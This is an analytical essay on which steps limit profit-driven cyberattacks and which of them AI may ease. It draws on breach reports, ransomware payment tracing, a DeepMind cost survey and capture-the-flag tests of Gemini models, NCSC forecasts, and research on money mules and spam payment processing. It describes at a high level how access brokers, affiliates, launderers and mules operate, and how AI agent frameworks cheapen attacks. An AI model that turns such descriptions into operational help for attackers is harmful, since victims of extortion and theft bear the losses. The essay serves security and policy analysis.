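# Which bottlenecks in cyberattacks AI relaxes: the evidence from breaches

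## The steps of an attack and how to tell which one is the limit

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or steal from computer systems. Criminals who attack for money have to find a weakness, get in, take control, persuade the victim to pay, and launder the payment. These steps, in order, are called the attack chain. Artificial intelligence can now help with many of them, and the improvement in what an attacker can do, or how cheaply, is called uplift. Uplift adds harm mainly when it eases the bottleneck, the step that limits how much an attacker achieves. Easing a step that already gave attackers more than they could use changes little.

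There are three main views about what limits crime for profit. Attackers may be short of ways into systems, victims who will pay, or skilled people to do the hours of work each victim takes.

### One case, from first weakness to spent money

Ransomware is software that scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can charge for the key. The case below is a composite about a fictional company, and the sums are made up unless a source is cited. The order of events follows the pattern that *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports in the ransomware intrusions that Google's Mandiant investigators handled in 2025.

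A manufacturer with 750 employees lets its staff log in from home through a network gateway. The gateway's maker has published a fix for a serious flaw, but the manufacturer has not installed it. The flaw is a known exploited vulnerability, meaning it is on the US government's list of software flaws that attackers have used. A criminal who searches full-time for such gateways finds this one and gains a first foothold in the network, called initial access. This criminal is an access broker, who sells the foothold to others instead of continuing the attack. The average price in early 2026 was only $439, according to figures in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, an annual study by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency.

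The buyer is an affiliate, a criminal who attacks with a ransomware group's software and shares the ransom with the group. Over several days, the affiliate spreads from the first machine to others (lateral movement), gains administrator privileges, copies contracts and payroll records, and disables the backups. Nobody at the manufacturer notices the break-in until the affiliate deliberately reveals it by encrypting the servers and leaving a note. The time between a break-in and its detection is called the dwell time.

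After two weeks of haggling, the manufacturer pays $150,000 in cryptocurrency. If it had refused, the group would have listed it on its website, and the listing would count as a leak-site claim. The group keeps a fifth, which leaves the affiliate with $120,000 on a public ledger that investigators can read. A specialist charges 15% to launder the money, which means turning it into funds the affiliate can spend without anyone tracing or reversing them. The specialist passes part of the sum through the bank accounts of money mules, people who receive stolen money and send it on. The affiliate ends up with $102,000, less the few hundred dollars for the foothold.

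### Where the standard descriptions stop

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, of the defence company Lockheed Martin, gave the best-known description of an attack as a chain in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They divided an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and "actions on objectives". The idea comes from military targeting, where planners speak of a chain because a failure at any link interrupts the whole. They argued that a defender therefore needs to block only one phase. They also came close to the bottleneck argument, noting that a new exploit for a flaw nobody else knows about is wasted if the intruder reuses old tools in other phases and defenders already block them.

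Their intruders were spies, whose goal is to steal files, so it makes sense for the chain to end with the theft. An extortionist who has stolen the same file hasn't made any money yet.

MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that most defenders use today, has the same shape. The American non-profit MITRE maintains it, and it sorts what attackers do into tactics (the goal at a given moment) and techniques (the means). According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), version 20 came out in October with 15 tactics and 227 techniques for ordinary corporate systems. The last tactic, Impact, covers damage to systems and data. It includes a single technique for taking money, Financial Theft, which groups ransomware with email fraud, investment scams and bank hacking. None of the 15 tactics covers laundering.

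*Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) describes a sister framework to ATT&CK for financial fraud, with two tactics that ATT&CK lacks. Positioning is the preparation a fraudster does after getting in, and Monetization is the conversion of stolen assets into funds the fraudster can use. MITRE staff built the framework from fraud incidents, so it does not describe ransomware as such. But a ransomware affiliate also has to turn the ransom into usable funds, so the attack chain has to continue past Impact, through payment and laundering.

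"Discovery" can mean an attacker finding a weakness or a defender noticing the attacker. In ATT&CK, it means an intruder learning the layout of the victim's network. AI could help attackers with the first kind of discovery while exposing them to the second, because a tool that tries a thousand possible entry points an hour will find more that are open but may also trigger more alerts. "Finding weaknesses" and "detection" are clearer terms for these two meanings.

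### Two models of the same gang

Suppose that every attempt is a lottery ticket. A gang's takings are then a product:

takings = attempts × chance of access × chance of control × chance of payment × average payment × (1 − laundering cost)

The chance of success at each step applies only to the attempts that succeeded at the step before. For example, a gang might make 1,000 attempts a year and get into 5% of its targets, which gives it 50 footholds. It wins control of the network in 40% of those cases, or 20. A quarter of these victims pay, so the gang receives $1 million from five victims at an average of $200,000 each. Laundering costs it 20%, leaving $800,000.

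Doubling any one of the first five factors doubles takings, so the funnel has no bottleneck in the strict sense. But the factors differ in how much they can improve. Because no chance can exceed 100%, this gang could multiply its takings by at most 20 through better access, 2.5 through better control and 4 through more persuasive extortion. Laundering has the least room for improvement, since even free laundering would raise takings by only a quarter. Because gains compound, a tool that improved each of the first five factors by 20% would multiply takings by about 2.5, so modest improvements to every factor can matter more than a large improvement to one.

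Now suppose instead that each step is a workshop that can process only so many cases a year. Output equals the capacity of the slowest workshop:

output = the smallest of (footholds obtained, networks worked through, negotiations handled, payments laundered)

In this model, the gang starts with the same 50 footholds. Its staff have time to work through 20 networks and could negotiate with 30 victims, and its launderers have spare capacity. It therefore extorts 20 victims, a quarter of them pay $200,000 each, and the gang has $800,000 after laundering, as before. The two models give different results only when one of these numbers changes.

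| What AI improves | Takings in the funnel | Takings in the capacity model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Access doubles | $1.6 million | $0.8 million |
| Control doubles | $1.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Access and control both double | $3.2 million | $1.2 million |

In the capacity model, doubling access gives the gang 50 more footholds that nobody has time to use. Doubling control helps, but only until the gang reaches 30 victims, the most its negotiators can handle. Uplift that doesn't help now can also become useful later. If the gang automates both network work and negotiation, so that neither limits it, 100 footholds would bring in $4 million, where 50 would have brought in $2 million. So a finding that better access adds no harm applies only to gangs as they work today.

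Real crime has features of both models. Whether a victim pays depends on chance and persuasion, which suits the funnel, but an affiliate's working week is a capacity. The funnel also treats its factors as independent, and they may not be. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), from Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases for victims, describes large companies that have grown tired of repeated thefts of the same customer data and see little point in dealing with the thieves. If more attacks make victims less willing to pay, doubling the attempts brings in less than double the money.

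### Three tests for a bottleneck

A single year's figures cannot show whether the funnel model or the capacity model is right, because both are consistent with 50 footholds and 20 extorted victims. In the funnel model the other 30 footholds failed, while in the capacity model they are unused. Economics suggests three places to look for evidence that could tell the two apart.

Prices are the easiest to check. If a scarce input limits the whole trade, buyers bid up its price. The average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures the monitoring firm Darkweb IQ gave Chainalysis. The fall is some evidence against a shortage of access, though an average can also fall because the access on sale got worse. Darkweb IQ adds that access with administrator powers over a whole company still sells at a premium, so that kind may be scarce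 even if ordinary access is plentiful. Prices also don't measure the scarcity of what criminals produce in-house, which includes much of their labour.

Another way to find the limiting step is to look for a queue, because unused inputs pile up in front of that step, as half-built cars do before a slow paint shop. Darkweb IQ describes an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory" in the access market, which may be such a queue. The footholds may also be too poor for anyone to want, and the test has to tell these two cases apart. Speed of delivery is a poor guide to whether there is a queue. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (Mandiant, 2026) reports that the median time between one group's break-in and a second group's gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. But it also notes that the second group can then use the foothold on its own timeline,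 so the waiting may have moved to after the handover.

The most direct test of whether a step is the limit is to make it easier and see whether total output rises. Analysts can't run this experiment on criminals, so they look for events that come close, such as the discovery of a new flaw in widely used software, or a police raid on a broker, which tests the reverse by making a step harder. Chainalysis offers weaker evidence from 2025, when ransom payments and leak-site claims ran above normal in the 30 days after the days on which access brokers received the most money. That would fit access being the limit, but it would fit equally well if affiliates bought access when they had free time, in which case their labour was the limit and the purchases only marked when it became available. Chainalysis adds that brokers also sell to each other and to buyers who have no interest in ransomware.

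### What the main data sources count

Most of the evidence for these tests comes from a few recurring publications, nearly all from companies that sell security services. The figures in these publications measure different things.

The broadest source is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which the American telecoms company Verizon published in May 2026. It covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025 and draws on nearly a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as one in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. The report includes more than 31,000 incidents and more than 22,000 breaches.

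An attack enters that dataset only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and the record reaches a contributor, so failed and blocked attacks are missing. This matters a great deal for the funnel, because nobody can work out the chance of gaining access without counting the failures. Verizon finds that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, but that share doesn't measure how often such attempts work. Verizon's margin of error for breaches, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, covers only random sampling error, not the bias from how attacks enter the dataset.

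Verizon leaves unknown values out of its percentages, so the shares lean towards methods that leave clear traces. Stolen passwords often don't, because the theft may have happened weeks earlier or on an employee's own device, as Sadayappan and colleagues point out. Verizon's categories also shift between editions. Security Point Break (2026) reported that part of the latest fall in the share for stolen credentials, to 13%, came from a change in how Verizon classifies pretexting, the use of an invented story to trick staff. The data are also already old for questions about AI, since they predate the surge in AI-assisted research into vulnerabilities (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*).

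Mandiant's M-Trends covers a narrower set of cases in more depth. It draws on more than 500,000 hours of the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. The victims are organisations that called in Mandiant, which a small firm with a routine infection is unlikely to do. A change in the mix of cases can move the headline figures by itself. Median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, largely because Mandiant handled more espionage and more cases of North Koreans hired under false identities, both of which go unnoticed for months. The rise is not evidence that ransomware gangs became stealthier.

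Different counting rules can change which starting point ranks first for ransomware attacks, even within one company's data. In Mandiant's M-Trends report, the most common is an earlier compromise by somebody else, at 30%. Sadayappan and colleagues, using Mandiant's ransomware cases from the same year, put the exploitation of flaws first, at a third. They included suspected as well as confirmed causes and left out cases that involved only data theft.

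Chainalysis estimates ransomware payments by identifying cryptocurrency addresses that belong to ransomware groups and adding up what they receive. Each total is a lower bound that grows as the company identifies more addresses. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* notes that Chainalysis later raised its figure for 2022 by 24%. Year-to-year comparisons can therefore mislead when one figure has had more time to be revised. Chainalysis's first estimate for 2025 is $820 million, about 1% above its first estimate for 2024, which was $813 million, but 8% below the revised 2024 figure of $892 million. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million. It is fair to describe payments as flat, but too early to say they are falling.

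FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime office, provides a partial check on this tracing by counting ransomware payments in the reports that financial institutions must file. Its total for 2023 was about $1.1 billion across 1,512 incidents, the same round figure that Chainalysis reached from the blockchain. The totals are somewhat closer than expected, since FinCEN's covers only payments reported to the United States and Chainalysis's is worldwide, but the match suggests that the tracing gives the right order of magnitude.

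Coveware publishes quarterly figures from its own cases. Three-quarters of its clients in the second quarter of 2026 had between 11 and 10,000 employees, and all had chosen to bring in professional help. Each quarter includes so few payments that a handful of large ones can distort the average. Between the first and second quarters, the average payment rose by 176% to $1,880,612 while the median halved to $150,000, chiefly because one group extracted very large sums from law firms. The average is the right figure for the funnel because it determines total takings, and multiplying a count of victims by the median would badly underestimate the gangs' income. The median is the better guide to what an ordinary victim pays. Coveware also has a commercial stake in the subject because it is part of Veeam, which sells backup software that helps victims avoid paying.

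The payment rate, the share of extortion victims who pay, depends on which victims are counted. Verizon reports that 31% of ransomware victims paid, and Chainalysis reports 28%. Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered ransomware and found that 48% of victims whose data the attackers had encrypted paid. Among Coveware's clients who faced only a threat to publish stolen data, 15% paid. Victims who are locked out of their servers have a stronger reason to pay than victims who face only a leak.

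Leak-site claims are the usual but weakest basis for counting attacks. Check Point Research (2026) monitored more than 70 sites in the first quarter of 2026 and counted 2,122 new victim names. The criminals who post these names want to appear active. Sadayappan and colleagues describe groups that invented victims or reposted old ones, and one prolific site whose claims seldom involved ransomware.

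Leak sites mostly list victims who refuse to pay, so their counts can rise even when the number of attacks doesn't. If there are 1,000 attacks in each of two years, and the share of victims who pay falls from 40% to 25%, the number of names posted rises from 600 to 750, a 25% increase. Leak-site claims rose by about 50% in 2025, when 28% of victims paid. For falling payment alone to explain that rise, 52% would have had to pay in 2024. So large a drop in one year seems unlikely, so attacks probably did increase, though by less than the claims suggest.

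No publication in this group counts attempts, the first factor in the funnel, or the hours criminals spend on each victim, the most important input to the capacity model. Leaked chats occasionally provide limited evidence. In messages from April and May 2024, cited by Sadayappan and colleagues, a member of the Basta ransomware group speculated that smaller companies would be more effective targets than the group's usual ones.

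## The case that getting in is the limit

Far more people would like to steal through a computer than know how to. Finding a flaw in software, writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and deceiving a careful employee all take expertise, time or money. On this view, these requirements have kept most would-be attackers out. If AI makes expertise easier to get, more people will attack, and those who already do will attack more often.

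The funnel model is the best support for this view, because the number of attempts has no ceiling. Suppose 1,000 people would attack companies if they could, but only 20 have the skill. If AI raises the number of skilled attackers to 200, attempts rise tenfold. Even if the newcomers get in only half as often, footholds rise by a factor of 5.5. For the gang in the earlier example, perfect extortion would have multiplied takings by only four.

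In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), Guo, Potter and colleagues reviewed research and reported attacks for each step of an intrusion. They concluded that AI could make attacking easier, particularly in reconnaissance (researching the target) and weaponization (preparing the exploit or malicious software), and that attackers would probably gain more than defenders in the short term. But most of the AI attacks on software they found existed only in research settings, while criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people, for example with phishing emails and faked voices.

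### The cost-collapse argument

The most developed version of this view comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger is AI drastically reducing the time, money or rare skills that some stages of an attack have required. One example is finding a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix exists yet, which can take an expert months. Reducing these requirements could let more people launch sophisticated attacks and let existing attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

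Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking AI's effect on cyberattacks much as economists track inflation, by re-estimating the cost of the same basket of typical attacks as AI models improve. To choose the attacks, they studied a catalogue by Google's threat-intelligence staff of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Mandiant's records of real intrusions. Many of the attempts were mundane requests for help with understanding published flaws, polishing fraudulent emails or adding encryption to existing malicious code. Counting attempts shows what attackers wanted from AI, but not how much it helped them.

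The team chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two common attacks on websites, and zero-day attacks. They looked for types that were common and severe, but also for types that AI seemed likely to help with, so their selection is a poor guide to how much AI would change cyberattacks in general.

To find the bottlenecks, the team first used Mandiant's reconstructions to list the hurdles in each type of attack. Ten offensive-security experts at Google then estimated the cost of repeating 13 of the most damaging attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, the WannaCry ransomware worm and the theft of customer data from Equifax. For each phase, they estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI, and how much would be spent on equipment and other expenses.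 The team priced the labour at $500,000 a year and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

| Phase | Average share of cost | Average cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | $206,700 | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | $44,800 | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | $525,000 | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | $19,300 | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | $15,800 | 4 |
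| Command and control | 6% | $17,300 | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | $8,300 | 2 |

Weaponization and reconnaissance, which both come before the break-in, together account for 55% of the cost. This is the survey's main support for the view that getting in is the hard part.

The figures are rough, and Rodriguez and colleagues call such estimates subjective. They asked experts for ranges instead of single numbers, and a second expert at least commented on every case, but six of the 13 attacks got a full estimate from only one expert. A single case can also change an average greatly. Excluding the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, in which spies reached many organisations through a tampered software update, lowers the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500.

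### Why a costly step need not be the limit

The average attack in the survey has 2.6 bottlenecks under the 10% rule. These are expensive steps, but an expensive step doesn't always limit the number of victims. Suppose a gang pays $200,000 for an exploit that opens 500 networks, but its staff have time to work through only 20. The exploit is the gang's largest expense. If AI makes it free, the gang saves $200,000 but still extorts only 20 victims.

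The gang could spend the saving on more staff, and a cheaper exploit would then lead to more victims after all. This works if any competent freelancer will do, but if the gang needs skilled people it can trust, money may not be enough to get them.

Even where money is the only limit, the survey implies a smaller effect than "collapse" suggests. If AI made weaponization and reconnaissance free and changed nothing else, the average attack would still cost about 45% as much as before, so the same budget would pay for a little over twice as many attacks.

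That arithmetic applies to attackers who can already manage every step. AI could matter much more to somebody who can't write an exploit at all, so the view is stronger as a claim about newcomers than about established gangs. But a newcomer to ransomware doesn't need to write an exploit, because access brokers sell footholds for a few hundred dollars on average. DeepMind's experts put the cost of weaponization at $206,700, but that figure is for the tools behind some of the worst attacks on record, and an extortionist can often make do with a way into an ordinary company.

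### What the models could do

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the resource-intensive work. They used 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver attacks a practice system to find hidden text. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of them: both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

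The results by skill fit poorly with the idea that AI would mainly help people get in. The model's success rate was 40% on operational security (avoiding detection and identification) and 30% on developing malware. It was only 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws, where the model often fell back on generic strategies. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the operational security challenges may have been easier because they relied less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. They judged that AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, rather than giving them breakthrough abilities.

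Later models do far better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, with 10 to 200 attempts at each, but completed none of 13 new challenges that simulated whole attacks. Google DeepMind still used this kind of phase-by-phase cost estimate to interpret those results when it decided whether the model was safe to release, so the survey's weaknesses have practical consequences.

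### The British forecast and the patch wave

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reached a similar view from classified and public information. In January 2024 it expected AI to help attackers with reconnaissance and social engineering (deceiving people to gain access or information). By May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it had shifted its emphasis to software flaws and judged it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development.

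It expected this to work in two ways. First, AI would further shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers, which had already shrunk to days, and so lead to more attacks on systems whose owners had not installed the fix. Second, skilled groups that could adapt or build their own models would get better at finding and using zero-days.

The forecast gives less support to the idea that AI will produce many capable new attackers. The NCSC thought that in the near term only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. It expected novices to improve "from a low base", using AI tools that skilled criminals offered as a service, and mostly to gather information opportunistically or cause disruption. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, so skilled people would still have to take part. The NCSC's *Artificial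 intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a successor to the forecast, extends the projections to 2028.

On 1 May 2026 the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a rush of urgent software updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Skilled people with AI tools were finding flaws that had built up over decades of neglected maintenance. Computer Weekly quoted him predicting a "forced correction" across all types of software, including open-source and commercial products. Releasing an update can help attackers work out where the flaw was, so a wave of updates could leave organisations that are slow to install them with many more known flaws at once.

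The wave of newly found flaws comes close to the most direct test of a bottleneck, since finding flaws has suddenly become easier. By early November 2026, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Yet Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. This would happen if attackers already had more flaws than they could use, but also if defenders found and fixed the flaws first, or if attackers needed more time to catch up. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expected the attacks to come and warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months.

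Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). It attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to agentic attack frameworks, software that lets an AI model carry out many steps of an intrusion with little human direction. These frameworks are cheap to run and search exhaustively, but they are noisy and so easy to detect. The attackers weren't exploiting new weaknesses, however, and the NCSC said a typical attacker could already get everything the tools inside the frameworks offered.

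This fits the view's claim about cheaper attempts. It is weaker evidence that more people are attacking, because the number of AI-assisted attacks also rises when established criminals start using AI. The evidence may also become outdated quickly. The NCSC published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on 1 December.

### Attackers who don't need to be paid

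Rodriguez and colleagues use Lockheed Martin's seven attack phases, which end at "actions on objectives", before any victim has paid. Their experts gave no estimates for negotiating or laundering a ransom. The survey therefore can't show that getting in limits crime for profit, even if its estimates are accurate.

Defenders of the view can reply that spies and saboteurs don't need a ransom. Six of the 13 attacks in the survey were state espionage or attacks on infrastructure, and for those the chain needs no further step for collecting money. Computer Weekly reported in June 2026 that Horne had said three-quarters of the past year's cyberattacks on critical UK infrastructure, such as hospitals and power supplies, could be traced to hostile states. Easier access could help these attackers do more harm even if extortion became no easier.

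But getting in isn't necessarily the limit even when attackers don't need to collect a payment. According to the NCSC findings that Martin reported, state-linked hackers often enter through internet-facing systems whose owners haven't installed an available fix. Many of these hackers may therefore already have ways in that they haven't used. SolarWinds, which sharply raised the survey's average for actions on objectives, was an espionage campaign, and its exceptional cost in that phase was for work the spies did after getting in.

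## The case that getting paid is the limit

A thief who gets into an account still has to get the money out, and on this view most crime for profit stalls at that point. Criminals already hold more stolen logins and footholds than they can turn into money, so a tool that gets them more access adds little to their income.

Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued in 2010 and 2012 that getting paid is the limit, after working out how thieves empty bank accounts. Ransomware has since changed how criminals get paid, so part of their argument no longer holds.

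### Why a stolen password isn't stolen money

Florêncio and Herley report in *Phishing and Money Mules* that 40% of phishing sites in 2007 targeted PayPal, while Fidelity and three other giant investment firms together drew less than 1% of attacks. Fidelity managed $1.3 trillion, about 100 times the $12 billion that passed through PayPal that year. Fidelity's logins were no harder to steal, since customers needed only a username and password, whereas PayPal offered an extra security device. Phishers likely preferred PayPal because it exists to send money to strangers, while money seldom leaves a savings account at Fidelity.

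Their explanation for why money is hard to extract starts with the US Federal Reserve's Regulation E, which limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly. The limit applies even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. Many banks refund the entire loss.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that banks must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password. If a password were enough to send money untraceably and irreversibly, a dishonest customer could move her savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund, doubling her money. No bank could afford to offer refunds on those terms. For payments that banks can't reverse, such as a Western Union transfer or a cashier's cheque, the customer has to appear in person, show identification and sign.

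This is a deduction from the banks' incentives, but some thefts from businesses support it. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley listed five cases in which thieves tried to take about $5 million in total and the banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of that. Stealing in small sums doesn't solve the problem either. A thief who takes $10,000 in 1,000 transfers of $10 needs every transfer to escape detection. If each transfer has a chance *p* of being detected, the thief has an even chance of success only if (1 − *p*)^1000 is at least 0.5, so *p* has to be below about 0.07%.

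Because a bank can reverse a transfer from a victim's account, thieves use a money mule, often somebody who has answered an advertisement for work at home. The thief sends the mule $9,000 from the victim's account. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends the other $8,100 abroad by wire transfer, which nobody can reverse.

| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the first transfer |
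|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

Florêncio and Herley describe the mule as the thief's real victim, because the thief's gain equals the mule's loss. But a mule with few assets can't repay the bank, which is left with a bad debt. Either way, the stolen password only inflates the mule's bank balance for long enough to send the wire.

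Mules are also hard to manage. Each one is useful only until a victim reports the theft, so the thief wants to move as much money as possible quickly. But a large sum may tempt the mule to keep it, and a rapid series of transfers may alert the mule's bank. Florêncio and Herley thought managing mules might be harder than stealing passwords.

### Cheap logins and scarce mules

If mules are the bottleneck, stolen logins should be cheap, and they were. Sellers asked at most about 5% of an account's balance, and sometimes far less, such as $5 for an account holding $5,000. A seller who could empty the account would be unlikely to give up the other 95%.

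The price test has two weaknesses here. The prices were only asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account of anyone observing a sale. They had also suggested in 2009 that criminals cheat each other so often that buyers pay little for any login, real or fake, so low prices could reflect distrust as well as a shortage of mules.

Other evidence suggests that criminals had far more stolen bank logins than mules to move the money. Researchers who examined a single network of infected computers, Torpig, found 8,310 stolen bank logins in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Cisco estimated in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled a single transfer, worth just under $10,000 to the gang. At one transfer per mule, using every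 login from Torpig would have taken about 300,000 mules a year.

A single break-in could require many people to move the stolen money. In a theft that Krebs on Security (2012) described, an employee of Primary Systems, a St. Louis firm that installs security systems, clicked on one infected email. The thieves added 26 money mules to the company's payroll and sent them about $180,000 overnight, in payments of $5,000 to $9,000.

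Other reports suggest that willing mules were not scarce. According to SecurityWeek, some mule operations had hundreds of applicants, and people who knowingly took part tended to open accounts at several banks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security researcher shows money mules know exactly what they are doing* describes a mule whose first transfer, of $4,910, never arrived because the victim's bank reversed it. He told his recruiter that he knew it was a scam and offered to open more accounts.

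The scarce resource may therefore have been bank accounts that could still pass money on without arousing suspicion. Florêncio and Herley allowed for this in 2012, when they named the banks' own fraud detection as another possible bottleneck. Many of the unused logins may also have been worthless. Still, a shortage of mules and fraud detection both make it harder to get money out, so uncertainty about which mattered more does little to weaken the view that getting paid is the limit.

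### Following spam to the bank

*Click Trajectories* (2011), a study of spam advertising by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, provides much better data on how criminals collect payment. It traced the trade from the email to the delivered parcel. Between August and October 2010, the researchers gathered nearly a billion web links from spam, using feeds from anti-spam companies and from infected machines under the researchers' control. Automated browsers visited the advertised sites, and software grouped the pages that looked alike.

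The team then identified 45 sales programs for medicines, imitation luxury goods or counterfeit software. The programs supplied the shops, goods and payment processing. They paid independent spammers a commission for bringing in customers, much as ransomware groups share ransoms with affiliates.

To find out where the money went, researchers attempted 120 purchases of goods advertised in spam, using a new prepaid Visa card each time so that they could match each payment to a bank. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases and completed 56. Only 13 banks received payments, and three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods.

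Those banks were also hard to replace. A spammer could buy a new web address for less than $1 and choose among thousands of hosting companies, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange. The team kept buying for four months after the main study and saw some programs change banks, but almost always to another bank on the original list. Only one new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues call payment a bottleneck because it is the step at which spammers have the fewest alternatives if defenders intervene. That step may not be the one that limits sales. A pharmacy with a working merchant account could presumably have taken more orders, so more spam would have brought in more money. Spammers may also have relied on a few banks partly for convenience. Stefan Savage, a co-author of the study, said there was no shortage of smaller institutions willing to take riskier business, according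 to Krebs on Security.

Brand owners soon began buying counterfeits to identify the banks that received the money, then complaining to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine those banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programs over two years, including the period of this campaign. Online card sales of counterfeit software collapsed where brand owners persistently pursued the accounts. Less careful campaigns against pharmacies closed some programs and pushed others towards riskier ways of taking payment. Losing a bank could mean weeks of work for a seller and the loss of hundreds of thousands of dollars that the bank had held back as security.

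Nicholas Weaver, who also worked on *Click Trajectories*, gives a more triumphant account in *The Ransomware Problem Is a Bitcoin Problem* (2021). He writes that the Viagra spam business "effectively died" within a year. But sellers learned to evade the method. By 2016, payment processors were trying to detect and refuse investigators' test purchases while letting real customers through (McCoy, 2016).

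The campaign is strong evidence that sellers depended on a few banks, but weaker evidence that banking had limited their sales beforehand. Blocking any essential step stops a business's sales, whether or not that step was the limit before. A power cut halts a car factory even if a slow paint shop normally limits its output.

### Crime as a start-up

A count of banks or mules describes a crime at one moment. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) instead treats each type of cybercrime as a new business and examines how it grows. Its framework covers the infrastructure that lets the crime begin, the barriers to entry, how the crime scales, what obstructs scaling, why defenders fail and what eventually limits growth. One such limit is saturation, when the opportunity itself is running out, so removing a bottleneck won't help.

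Password theft, as Florêncio and Herley described it in 2012, fits this framework well. Almost anyone could start stealing passwords, and malware could collect them in bulk, but recruiting mules was slow. New thieves also tended to keep arriving until the average thief earned no more than they could elsewhere, while banks and browser makers responded by improving their defences, which left less money to steal.

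AI may let more people attack, but this will increase thieves' total takings only if the newcomers can also get money out. Suppose 100 thieves share the $10 million a year that the available money mules can move. If AI lets another 900 people steal passwords, there will be many more attacks, but total takings won't change and the average thief's income will fall from $100,000 to $10,000.

Criminals also have trouble raising money to expand. A Light Blue Touchpaper blog post summarizing the work compares a gang to a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". The gang can't attract venture capital or sell shares, so its profits have to pay for new tools and services as well as wages. Trouble getting paid can therefore slow investment in every other part of the attack chain.

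Florêncio and Herley were more pessimistic about criminal business than later events justified. They called password theft a terrible business, partly because no court enforces contracts between thieves. Yet Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry in which coders, managers and street criminals work together in groups that resemble firms. His examples include the ransomware groups DarkSide, which attacked the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, and REvil, which attacked the software company Kaseya the same year. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) point out in *Plug and Prey?* that criminals can also buy services from specialists, which lowers the barriers to entry.

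### The businesses that Regulation E left out

Krebs objected that the argument about refunds overlooked the main victims, small and medium-sized businesses. Regulation E protects consumers, but these businesses often had to bear their own losses. In the blog post *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, jabenninghoff agrees with Krebs and adds that Florêncio and Herley cited business transfers that banks had reversed but left out those they hadn't. The recovery of $4 million out of $5 million is therefore a poor guide to how much businesses usually get back.

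People also disagreed about how often businesses bore the loss. Jim Woodhill, who campaigned for victims, argued in a comment under Krebs's article on Primary Systems that courts had begun to hold banks liable under other laws.

Florêncio and Herley considered small businesses but thought the opportunity was modest. The United States had 1.25 million businesses with between 10 and 1,000 employees. If thieves robbed 1% of them each year and took $10,000 from each, roughly what one mule can move, they would make $125 million. If each theft were as large as the one at Primary Systems, the same 12,500 robberies would bring in $2.25 billion.

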